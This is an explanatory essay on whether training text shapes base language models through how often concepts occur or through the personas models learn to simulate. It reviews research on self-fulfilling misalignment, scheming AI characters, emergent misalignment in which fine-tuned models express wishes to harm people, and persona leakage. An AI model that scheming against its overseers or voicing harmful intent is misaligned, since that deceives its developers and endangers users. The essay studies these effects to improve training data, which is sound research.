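# Concept frequency and persona as separate influences on base language models

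## Base models, concepts and personas

A base language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the corpus, until it can estimate how almost any document continues from its opening. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models and learn to behave as assistants mostly in later training.

The training corpus could shape what a base model writes in two separate ways. Some subjects take up far more of the text than others, and a model may bring up the common ones more readily in any context. The text also includes real and fictional people, and a model may learn to continue a document the way its speaker would. The two influences are easy to confuse because both come from the same documents. Detective novels, for example, contain many murders and many detectives, so a model trained on them might mention murder because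 the subject is common or because it is writing as a detective would.

### How developers build a base model

The model predicts tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token wₙ₊₁ given the preceding tokens w₁ to wₙ. The model should give "Paris" nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is", but spread the probability over a dozen words after "My favourite colour is". To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The same opening can lead to different continuations because the program draws each token at random according to these probabilities.

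During pretraining, the main stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in a document. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This procedure rewards truth and politeness only to the extent that they help predict the text.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process of training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and all the training data is public. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A further stage taught the models to handle long documents. Finally, post-training turned the base models into assistants in three steps. These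 were fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model produces itself.

Developers partly decide how often a subject comes up in training. Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and built a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion, and they note that such a mix may repeat some of the data or raise its share. They also added instructions and worked reasoning to the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. So a base model may have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Some writers use the term "base model" only for a model that has just finished pretraining. It is more convenient to include midtrained models, since they still only predict the next token.

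### Prompting a base model to speak as someone

A base model does not reliably answer questions. Given "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", it may well continue with more questions about carpets, as if the text were a list at the top of a help page. To get an answer, one can write a document that the answer would naturally continue.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the usual way to prompt a base model to take part in a dialogue. The prompt opens with a preamble that announces a dialogue and describes one of the participants. A few sample exchanges follow, with each speaker's name and a colon before their words, and then the user's text. The most plausible continuation is a reply from the character described in the preamble. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early prompt of this kind that contained fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful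 "Assistant". The prompt changes the probabilities of different continuations without changing the model, so the same model will write as a ship's captain if the preamble describes one.

A prompt seldom determines a single character, though. Shanahan and colleagues compare the situation to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object but hasn't chosen one. Each answer only has to agree with the earlier ones, so if the player asks for the final answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Similarly, at any point in a conversation the model has a range of possible speakers, and each new line narrows or shifts that range.

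### Concepts and characters

*Concept frequency* is how often a concept, or a pair of concepts together, occurs in the training text. In a corpus of recipes, salt is common and saffron is rare, and fish appears with lemon far more often than with chocolate. Concepts are harder to count than words, because a story can be about betrayal without using the word "betrayal".

*Salience* is how readily a model brings up or represents a concept in a given context, whoever is speaking. In a town where the river flooded last spring, for example, the mayor, the baker and the children at the bus stop all mention the flood, though they have little else in common. How far a concept's frequency in the text produces salience in the model is an empirical question. A concept may also be salient without appearing in the output, because the model may represent it in its activations, the internal numbers it computes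 as it reads or writes.

A *persona* is a character with stable traits that the model simulates, such as a forum regular, a robot in a novel or an AI assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) object, with some justification, that researchers use the word vaguely. They define a persona by the source of the text, as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally to colleagues and casually to friends still has one persona, because they respond consistently to each kind of situation. Predicting their behaviour therefore requires knowing both the persona and the situation. The definition also requires consistent values, so a shared tone of voice is not enough.

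In *role selection*, the model infers from the prompt which persona is speaking. People do the same with short pieces of text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with a sentence by someone who has used a moisturiser for six weeks and is delighted with the difference. Most readers will picture a satisfied customer writing a product review, and will expect the next sentence to be about dry skin rather than the chemistry of glycerol.

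*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia to explain why training on prediction alone would produce this ability. The encyclopedia has three types of author, in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of claims, type B authors believe another, and the third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is unsigned and has a single author, who writes only what they believe. A model that had learned only how common each claim is in the whole encyclopedia would mix A and B claims in every article. It would predict badly, because two thirds of the articles contain no such mixture. To do better, it has to infer from the first few claims which type of author is writing.

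Suppose the two sets of claims are equally large and do not overlap, and authors pick their claims at random. An article that opens with an A claim cannot come from a B author, and it is twice as likely to come from an A author as from one who believes both sets, who would open with a B claim half the time. A second A claim doubles the odds to four to one, and after five they are 32 to one. Andreas grants that real authors write to achieve things and that their beliefs do not reduce to lists of propositions. The example still shows why frequency and role selection are different things to learn, and why a good predictor of text by many authors would need both.

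### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave this line of thought its current name in February 2026. The persona selection model holds that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. People who talk to an AI assistant are mostly dealing with that character. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, uses Hamlet to distinguish the character from the model that simulates it. One can discuss Hamlet's goals and beliefs without supposing that he is real, or that those goals and beliefs belong to the paper he is printed on.

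*The persona selection model* formally describes pretraining as giving the model a probability distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about what the Assistant in a dialogue is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then supplies evidence in the form of examples that pair an input x with an output y. Each example adds weight to hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y and takes weight from those that predict the opposite. For instance, training on a patient reply to an insult favours an even-tempered Assistant over an irritable one, and may also favour other traits that tend to go with an even temper in the corpus. The result is a posterior, meaning the distribution after the evidence is taken into account, so the conversation at hand can still affect which version of the Assistant appears.

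The statement comes with disclaimers. Post-training can teach new skills, such as Anthropic's own syntax for calling software tools, which no character in the corpus knows. The Assistant does not have to be a single coherent person in every context, and Marks and colleagues leave open how complete the persona account is. For base models, the relevant half of the theory is the first, the claim that the characters are already there before post-training begins.

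Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. Andreas argued in 2022 that a text predictor can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators and their characters as simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues applied these terms to chatbots in 2023. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) discussed the Assistant, a character that its developers specified so little that models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about language models.

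### A corpus full of scheming AIs

That last suggestion could be a problem, because much of what people write about AI is about AI going wrong. Marks and colleagues name the Terminator, HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and the AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, a stock example in discussions of AI's dangers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that the material ranges from fiction to technical papers on *scheming*, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it.

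Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a powerful model that learns to predict such texts may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Turner also said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical". Tice and colleagues call the effect *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the developers intended.

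If the warning is right and a base model trained on such a corpus has some tendency towards scheming, what exactly has it learned?

A base model that has seen many plots in its training text may have become more likely to write about scheming in general. If so, its continuations of a parish priest's letter, a ship's log and a chatbot transcript will all contain more intrigue than they would have after training on a different corpus. Alternatively, the model may have learned something about AI characters in particular. In that case, it will portray a robot gardener as scheming but the priest as no less honest than before.

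One way to test the two explanations is to keep the situation the same and change the speaker, but counting mentions of scheming in an AI character's replies will not distinguish them. Stories about scheming AIs make the pairing of AI with scheming more frequent, as well as scheming itself, so a model may bring up scheming whenever AI is the subject, no matter who is talking. A human columnist reviewing a new chatbot would speculate about its hidden motives without being a schemer, and an AI character might raise the subject just as often, even if only to deny scheming. The persona explanation makes the narrower prediction that the AI speaker should *act* like a schemer, even when the prompt hasn't mentioned scheming AIs, and that a human speaker in the same position should not.

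Tice and colleagues define a base model's *alignment prior* as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws from when conditioned to act as a particular persona. If the corpus has taught the model about AI characters, this distribution should be clearly more misaligned for an AI persona than for a human one. The two distributions should be much more alike if the corpus has only made scheming salient.

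Some people doubt that writing about misaligned AI matters much. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger imagines a model with just two personas, one good and one bad. He guesses that more discussion of misalignment in the corpus might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, a factor of about four in the odds, and that post-training would then apply vastly more pressure. janus replied that an alignment method is brittle if exposure to certain ideas is enough to break it. Both comments are about the finished assistant and don't address what the base model learned. Hubinger also assumes in his example that the effect works through personas.

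The answer matters for choosing training data. If the problem is salience, the remedy is to remove or dilute material on the subject, whether the conspirators in it are humans or AIs. If the problem is what the model expects of AI characters, the remedy is to change the portrayal of AIs in the corpus, and material about human deceivers such as Iago can stay. Marks and colleagues favour the second remedy. They propose writing stories in which AIs behave admirably and mixing them into pretraining or midtraining, an approach that Tice and colleagues have tried in pretraining. The two remedies can conflict. A story in which an AI declines a chance to deceive its makers provides a good example on the persona view, but it also adds to the material about AI and deception that the salience view recommends reducing.

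## How topic and speaker enter a model's predictions

The salience explanation and the persona explanation both concern the probability that a model continues a prompt x with some text y. One can break that probability down by who might be speaking and what subject might come up:

p(y | x) = Σ over r of p(r | x) × [ Σ over c of p(c | r, x) × p(y | r, c, x) ]

Here r stands for a role, such as an AI assistant or a newspaper columnist, and c for a topic, such as AI takeover or the weather. The *role weight*, p(r | x), is the probability that r is the speaker, given the prompt x. The *topic rate*, p(c | r, x), is the probability that this speaker writes about topic c. The *behaviour rate*, p(y | r, c, x), is the probability that this speaker writes y when on that topic. The total probability of y given the prompt, p(y | x), is the product of these three terms, summed over every pairing of role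 and topic.

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, use a simpler version with personas and no topics. They weight each persona r, given a prompt x, by Bayes' rule, p(r | x) = p(x | r) p(r) / p(x). A persona gains weight if it was common to begin with, which raises p(r), or if it would be likely to write the prompt, which raises p(x | r). Choi and Li used the rule to fill a prompt with sample statements that were much more probable from the persona they wanted than from the model in general. They then tested whether the model would agree with further statements, for each of 99 personas, including a narcissistic one. The base model GPT-J answered as the persona would 58.4% of the time with three random samples and 67.0% with three chosen by the rule. The increase is in the predicted direction, though guessing would give about 50%.

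*R²A* (2026) similarly distinguishes persona selection, which corresponds to the role weight, from persona realisation, which covers everything the chosen persona then does. Separating the topic rate from the behaviour rate matters here because a persona may raise a subject often without behaving badly when it comes up.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any text predictor and any list of roles and topics that covers all the cases. It therefore can't show that a model contains personas. It is useful because it makes claims about training data more specific. For example, someone who thinks that stories about scheming AIs make a model worse has to say which of the three quantities the stories change.

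### Where frequency can act

Concept frequencies in a corpus can affect all three quantities, not only the topic rate. If the corpus contains more chatbot transcripts, a model will be more likely to treat an unlabelled dialogue as involving a chatbot. More articles about AI takeover may make the subject come up more often. If the AIs in those articles usually deceive their makers, the model may assign a high behaviour rate to deception by AI characters.

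The persona explanation is also about frequency, in a sense, but the model learns something like a separate set of frequencies for each kind of speaker.

Tice and colleagues define the alignment prior as the distribution of good and bad behaviour for a given persona. In this scheme, the prior is a mixture, because fixing the persona removes the role weight but leaves the topic rate and the behaviour rate. It reduces to the behaviour rate only if the test scenario also sets the topic.

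Frequency can also affect how well a model represents something, and the formula has no separate term for this. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, and worse when the correct answer was improbable text, even if the task was deterministic. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 was asked to decode a message in a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The speaker and the task were the same in both cases, so a change of persona is a poor explanation for the difference. Models might also do worse on rare concepts whichever character they are writing.

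### An invented example

Suppose a base model gets an opening that is equally likely to come from an AI or a human. The AI turns to the subject of AI takeover 10% of the time, and the human 2%. Once on the subject, the AI does something bad, such as lying to its operators, 50% of the time, and the human 20%. Neither does anything bad on other subjects. These numbers are invented.

The AI role contributes 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 2.5%, and the human role contributes 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.2%, so bad acts appear in 2.7% of continuations. A change in the training data could either double both topic rates, to 20% and 4%, raise the weight of the AI role to 90%, or raise the AI's rate of bad acts on the topic to 90%.

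| Share of continuations | Original model | Topic rates doubled | AI role at 90% | AI's bad-act rate at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad acts, all speakers | 2.7% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Takeover comes up, all speakers | 6% | 12% | 9.2% | 6% |
| Bad acts when the speaker is human | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Bad acts when the speaker is an AI | 5% | 10% | 5% | 9% |

The total rises to around 5% in every case, so a researcher who measured only the total couldn't tell which change had taken place. Counting mentions of takeover helps, because they double when the topic rates double and stay at 6% when only the AI's conduct gets worse. But mentions also rise when the AI role gets more weight, because AIs bring up takeover more often in this example. The human speaker's bad acts distinguish higher topic rates from a heavier AI role, because they double, from 0.4% to 0.8%, only when the topic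 has become more common for everyone.

### Tests that follow from the formula

One test is to fix the role with a prompt that leaves no doubt that an AI is speaking. The role weight can then no longer affect the result, so an increase in bad acts must come from the topic rate or the behaviour rate. Another test is to switch the speaker between an AI and a human while keeping the situation the same. A change that appears only with the AI speaker suggests that the model has learned something about AI characters, though it may have learned only that they talk about takeover more. One therefore also needs to count how often takeover comes up in text whose opening mentions neither AI nor takeover.

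The most informative test is to train two models on the same number of stories about AI takeover, with the AI seizing power in one set and declining to in the other. In the invented example, suppose both sets double the topic rates, while the AI's bad-act rate rises to 90% with the first set and falls to 20% with the second. Takeover then comes up in 12% of both models' continuations, but bad acts occur in 9.4% of the first model's and 2.4% of the second's. Compared with the original model, the second has twice as many continuations about takeover but slightly fewer with bad acts. If only salience mattered, the two trained models would produce bad acts at the same rate.

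In practice, none of these tests separates topic from role quite as well, partly because each is evidence for the other. In the original version of the example, the AI accounts for 5 of the 6 percentage points of takeover mentions. A prompt that mentions takeover to fix the topic, but doesn't name a speaker, therefore also makes the AI a more likely speaker, raising its role weight from 50% to 83%.

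Naming a speaker can likewise change more than the researcher intended. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) checks for this with pairs of unrelated choices, made by a persona with a high or low taste for risk. The persona should affect the choice between two sales regions but not the choice between two phone cases of different colours. The check needs both choices because a model that ignored the persona would also choose phone cases consistently. A comparison of AI and human speakers needs a similar check, because the word "AI" in a prompt may affect much more than who is speaking.

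A persona can change which facts seem relevant. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that run on the same system and differ only in their persona descriptions. Their factual answers were equally accurate, but the personas affected the answers' completeness, tone and humour. In the formula's terms, the topic rate depended on the role.

In *Story Imprinting*, Cocola and colleagues (2026) trained Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. The helper was kind and useful in half the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, the kind helpers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. Both reactions appeared equally often, and the researchers repeated the training with bees and crows swapped, in case one was easier to learn. A model that had learned only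 how often each reaction occurred should have produced both at similar rates. In ordinary chats, though, the Assistant produced the kind helper's reaction about 50% of the time and the dismissive helper's about 10%. Instructions to be dismissive reversed the preference.

Cocola and colleagues largely reproduced the pattern in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, using sample dialogues to set up a helpful or an unpleasant character. This is good evidence that a model can attach a behaviour to a type of speaker when the frequencies are equal, but weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, where such stories are a tiny part of the data. Transfer in the base model was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling a pretraining corpus.

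Their results also complicate the choice of remedy, because the characters in these stories were all human. Under the persona explanation, a developer worried about scheming AIs could have left human deceivers in the corpus. In another experiment, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Preliminary trials with AI characters didn't produce significantly more transfer than the human stories. If that holds up, the relevant roles may be something like "polite adviser" and "dismissive adviser", and whether a character is human or AI may matter less than expected.

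### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Researchers often train a finished model a little further and infer from the change what was already in it. This inference is easiest if fine-tuning only reweights the model's hypotheses about who is writing, so that the result is still a text predictor. Marks and colleagues call this view "fine-tuning = conditioning", and it is a strict form of the updating in the persona selection model. In the formula, fine-tuning would then change the role weights but not each role's behaviour.

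The main evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to express wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the insecure code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical in both versions, but a different sort of person would have written each, so the amount of insecure code can't explain the difference.

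The same work traced the effect to a small set of directions in the activations that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on a character the model already had. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument from behaviour. Emergent misalignment tends to be coherent and to persist across tasks, whereas one would expect scattered errors if the model had only absorbed bad content.

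A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught and very few are malicious, so if the models had stayed good-natured, one could have said that they had correctly inferred an ordinary bad programmer. A co-author replied that the training examples look egregious, and that the relevant comparison is with the model before fine-tuning.

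In some sense both are right. Suppose one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers are ten times as likely as others to write such code. Seeing the code then raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1%. Malice is still rare, as the objector expected, but the author claimed only that it becomes more likely. The commenter's wider request, for surprising predictions made in advance, still seems to me a fair standard for the theory.

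Marks and colleagues think that pure conditioning is too strong a claim. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads) and a script to poison a city's water supply (tails). Continuing the user's message after "it came up", the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 such prompts, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. If post-training had only taught the model what the Assistant is like, the model should still have predicted heads and tails about equally in the user's message. One explanation is *persona leakage*, in which the Assistant's traits spread to other text that the model writes.

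*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data impairs a model's ability to represent characters and keep them apart, as well as making it favour nasty ones. The evidence is that models answering questionnaires as various personas gave cruder, more binary answers after this training. Either leakage or collapse could make a human character behave worse after training, which a researcher using the role-switching test might mistake for a general increase in salience.

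*Story Imprinting* raises a different difficulty, because a third-person story about a human is not direct evidence about the Assistant's character, and no familiar type of person responds to "don't" by talking about bees. Cocola and colleagues suggest that when the model's internal state during a chat resembles its state at the corresponding point in the stories, it produces the behaviour that followed in the stories. Because resemblance comes in degrees, this account doesn't require the model to first identify which of several characters is speaking.

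### What counts as a persona

Some people use "persona" for any distinct source of text. In this sense, an encyclopedia article has a persona. One commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues extends the term to automated weather stations. Another commenter prefers "text generating processes", since base models can also continue financial data.

The wide usage of "persona" has some appeal because a base model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code. A notebook's metadata has no speaking character, but the model had clearly inferred a source.

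The wide usage of "persona" leaves nothing for salience to explain. If encyclopedia articles about AI often mention takeover, that counts as a trait of the encyclopedia persona. Any difference between two contexts can count as a difference between two personas, so no experiment could show an effect of frequency that wasn't also an effect of persona.

The definition from Minder and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring consistent values across a speaker's documents. A schemer will still scheme when working in a kitchen, whereas an encyclopedia that covers AI takeover at length has no such tendency to carry over into its article on lighthouses. One can therefore test whether a model has learned a persona by moving the speaker to an unrelated subject and checking whether the same values guide the speaker's choices.

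Under the narrower definition, it can be unclear whether an adviser who turns harmful after an insult has changed values or was vindictive all along. An encyclopedia's editors also arguably share a commitment to neutrality. Marks and colleagues list what exactly a persona is as an open problem. The narrower definition is still better for this purpose because it allows the persona explanation to turn out wrong. The formula can still include roles for notebooks and weather stations without treating them as characters.

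### How much the persona account covers

AI assistants make some mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare these mistakes to a story character's claim that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Both explanations fit the persona account. The line would challenge that account only if it had some purpose other than portraying the character, such as passing a coded message to readers. Marks and colleagues think most odd errors occur because the underlying model's limits prevent it from accurately portraying a competent assistant.

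That is plausible and fits the cipher result, but it could be used to explain away any awkward finding. Changing the role the model plays would help check it. A limit of the model should appear whether it writes as a professor or as a chatbot. If it miscounts only as a chatbot, it may have learned that chatbots are bad at counting.

Views differ on how much of a model lies outside its personas. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the model has its own alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the *operating system* view, it has no goals and only simulates the characters. On the *router* view, which falls between these, post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses among personas and can serve a goal none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could portray Alice, who knows about them but lies,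 or switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. On the *narrative* view, the model simulates a whole story, which may turn out badly even though the Assistant never planned that.

Marks and colleagues don't settle on any of these. The researcher Owain Evans guessed in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that most sophisticated agency in current models works through personas, though reward hacking (gaming the training signal) may be an exception. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more sceptical and treats the theory as an incomplete guide to current and future AI behaviour.

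The operating system view leaves the most room for a separate effect of frequency, and it is also the usual view of base models. In this view, the characters may account for all the goal-directed behaviour, while the engine determines how often a subject comes up and how well the model can write about it. One supporter, in the comments on the essay, gives each source of text a "measure" that is larger for simpler or more common concepts, which makes frequency part of the theory. In the router view, frequency enters mostly through the role weight. The shoggoth view is compatible with almost any effect of frequency and predicts none in particular.

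On the narrative view, frequency can affect a model's predictions through plots. A corpus full of trusted helpers who turn traitor might lead a model to predict betrayal by butlers and robots alike, and switching the role from robot to butler would show that the effect is general. But if only the robots in the corpus turn traitor, the same test can't distinguish a model that predicts that robots will be treacherous from one that predicts that stories about robots will end badly.

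## Corpus counts and what models represent

Researchers can look for an effect of frequency by counting how often a concept occurs in a model's training text and checking whether the count correlates with what the model gets right or how it represents the concept. This requires a public corpus, so most of the research uses a few open models, mainly the Allen Institute's OLMo family and EleutherAI's GPT-J.

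The prompts in these studies have a fixed format, often a few completed examples followed by an unfinished one. Only the concept changes, and the prompts don't assign the model a character. The same sort of person would write "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Bhutan is", so a model that completes only the first correctly was probably trained on more text about France than about Bhutan.

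### Early results on accuracy

The first studies compared corpus counts with models' accuracy. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J was over 70 percentage points more accurate on multiplication problems with the most frequent tenth of numbers than on those with the least frequent tenth. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

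In its cipher experiments, *Embers of Autoregression* used the probability of the whole answer instead of a count. In another experiment, GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The same team then tested o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the team made the tasks harder.

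Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. It did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. This is better evidence than a comparison of models trained on different corpora would be, because the same facts tend to be common in all large corpora. The rank correlations between five of them ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

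### Relations as linear maps

A correct answer is weak evidence of what happens inside the model, so Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared corpus counts with the model's activations in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet".

A language model processes text in a series of layers. By a middle layer, it has computed a list of numbers, s, that represents Miles Davis. At the last layer it has another list, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The calculation that leads from s to o is long and complicated. For some relations, however, a much simpler one gives nearly the same result:

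o ≈ Ws + b

Here W is a table of numbers that multiplies s, and b is a list of numbers added to the result. If the same W and b work for every musician, together they are called a *linear relational embedding* of the relation "plays the instrument". Currency conversion with a fixed fee has the same form, since one exchange rate and one fee are enough to convert any price. If no such embedding exists, the model may still give the right instrument for each musician, but it computes it in some less regular way.

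Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, following a method by Hernandez and colleagues. For each example, they measured how much a small change to each number in s would change each number in o. W is the average of these measurements, multiplied by a constant because the average tends to be too small. The list b is the average of what remains of o after subtracting the linear part.

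The researchers tested each embedding in two ways. *Faithfulness* is how often the simple calculation predicts the same object as the full model. *Causality* is how often editing the subject's representation with the embedding makes the model give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They relied mostly on causality because a model early in training may give the same answer to everything, which makes high faithfulness easy to achieve.

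### How many mentions a relation needs

To count the facts, Merullo and colleagues wrote a program that searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for some 10,000 subjects and objects. It counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed length of text that the model processes at once. The Allen Institute also publishes checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so the researchers could compare eight versions of OLMo, trained on between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, with the text each had received. GPT-J has no such record, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents in its corpus, which gives slightly higher numbers.

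Across 24 relations, the average number of subject-object co-occurrences had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. How often the two appear together evidently matters, not only how often each is mentioned.

There also seemed to be a threshold. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B is the smallest of the three, so small models may need more repetition, but three models are too few to be sure.

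The threshold did not depend on the stage of training. Relations common enough to pass it in the first 41 billion tokens already had good embeddings at that point, with 98% of training still to come. Even a capable model often lacked the embedding for a relation with few examples in its training data. This makes it less likely that the correlation is a by-product of general improvement in the model.

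The threshold doesn't mark the point at which a model starts to know something. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the corpus, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, while causality was 44%. For foods and their countries of origin, the embedding developed before accuracy did, and at one checkpoint causality was 65% while accuracy was 42%. By the end of training, the two measures were within 11 points of each other on average.

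Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the embeddings, because retraining the models on altered data was too expensive. When they tested eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation fell to 0.42. Co-occurrence is probably a poor measure for these relations, because the phrase "researching history" may seldom appear near the word "historian", even in text that makes clear what historians do.

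### Inferring the corpus from the model

The regular effect of frequency on representations also makes it possible to estimate frequency from them. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how often a term occurs in a corpus from the quality of the embeddings that involve it. On relations left out of the training, it estimated the object's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based only on the language model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer were about 30 percentage points less accurate. The embeddings therefore contain some information about frequency that a model's answers do not.

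The method partly transferred to a new model. After training on OLMo, it estimated 65% of the object frequencies in GPT-J's corpus to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's answers and confidence and 31% for always guessing the average. When it was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, its advantage was small, at 49% to 41%. Some errors were very large. The method estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, but the true number was 27,094.

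This method would be useful for AI models whose training data is secret, for example to find out how often AI appears alongside deception. But that requires estimating co-occurrences, and the method's estimates of these were hardly better than guessing the average.

### Features in a dictionary

Linear relational embeddings only cover relations that someone has thought to test. A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions in the activations automatically. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of directions, called a dictionary, using only a few for any one token. Each direction is called a feature, and many have an obvious meaning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found many features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner conflict. They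 also used features to steer what the model wrote.

They made dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features and searched each one for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts per category. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase containing its name and took the five most active features. A person then judged from written descriptions of those features whether any of them was specifically about the concept.

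Concepts that were more common in the text were more likely to have a feature in the dictionary. In a dictionary with N working features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it made up slightly less than 1/N of the text. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so a concept needed a little under one mention per 12 million tokens to have an even chance. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion features for the same chance. The relationship was similar for all four categories.

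This result is limited evidence about the model itself, because a dictionary with limited space can rebuild the activations best by using its features for whatever comes up most often, even if the model represents common and rare concepts equally well. Templeton and colleagues note that they built the dictionaries from text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so they could not tell which was responsible. Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest dictionary. The model may also represent something rare by combining features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Sonnet was also a finished assistant, not a base model. The embeddings in OLMo are better evidence that frequency affects what a base model represents.

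### Changing the counts

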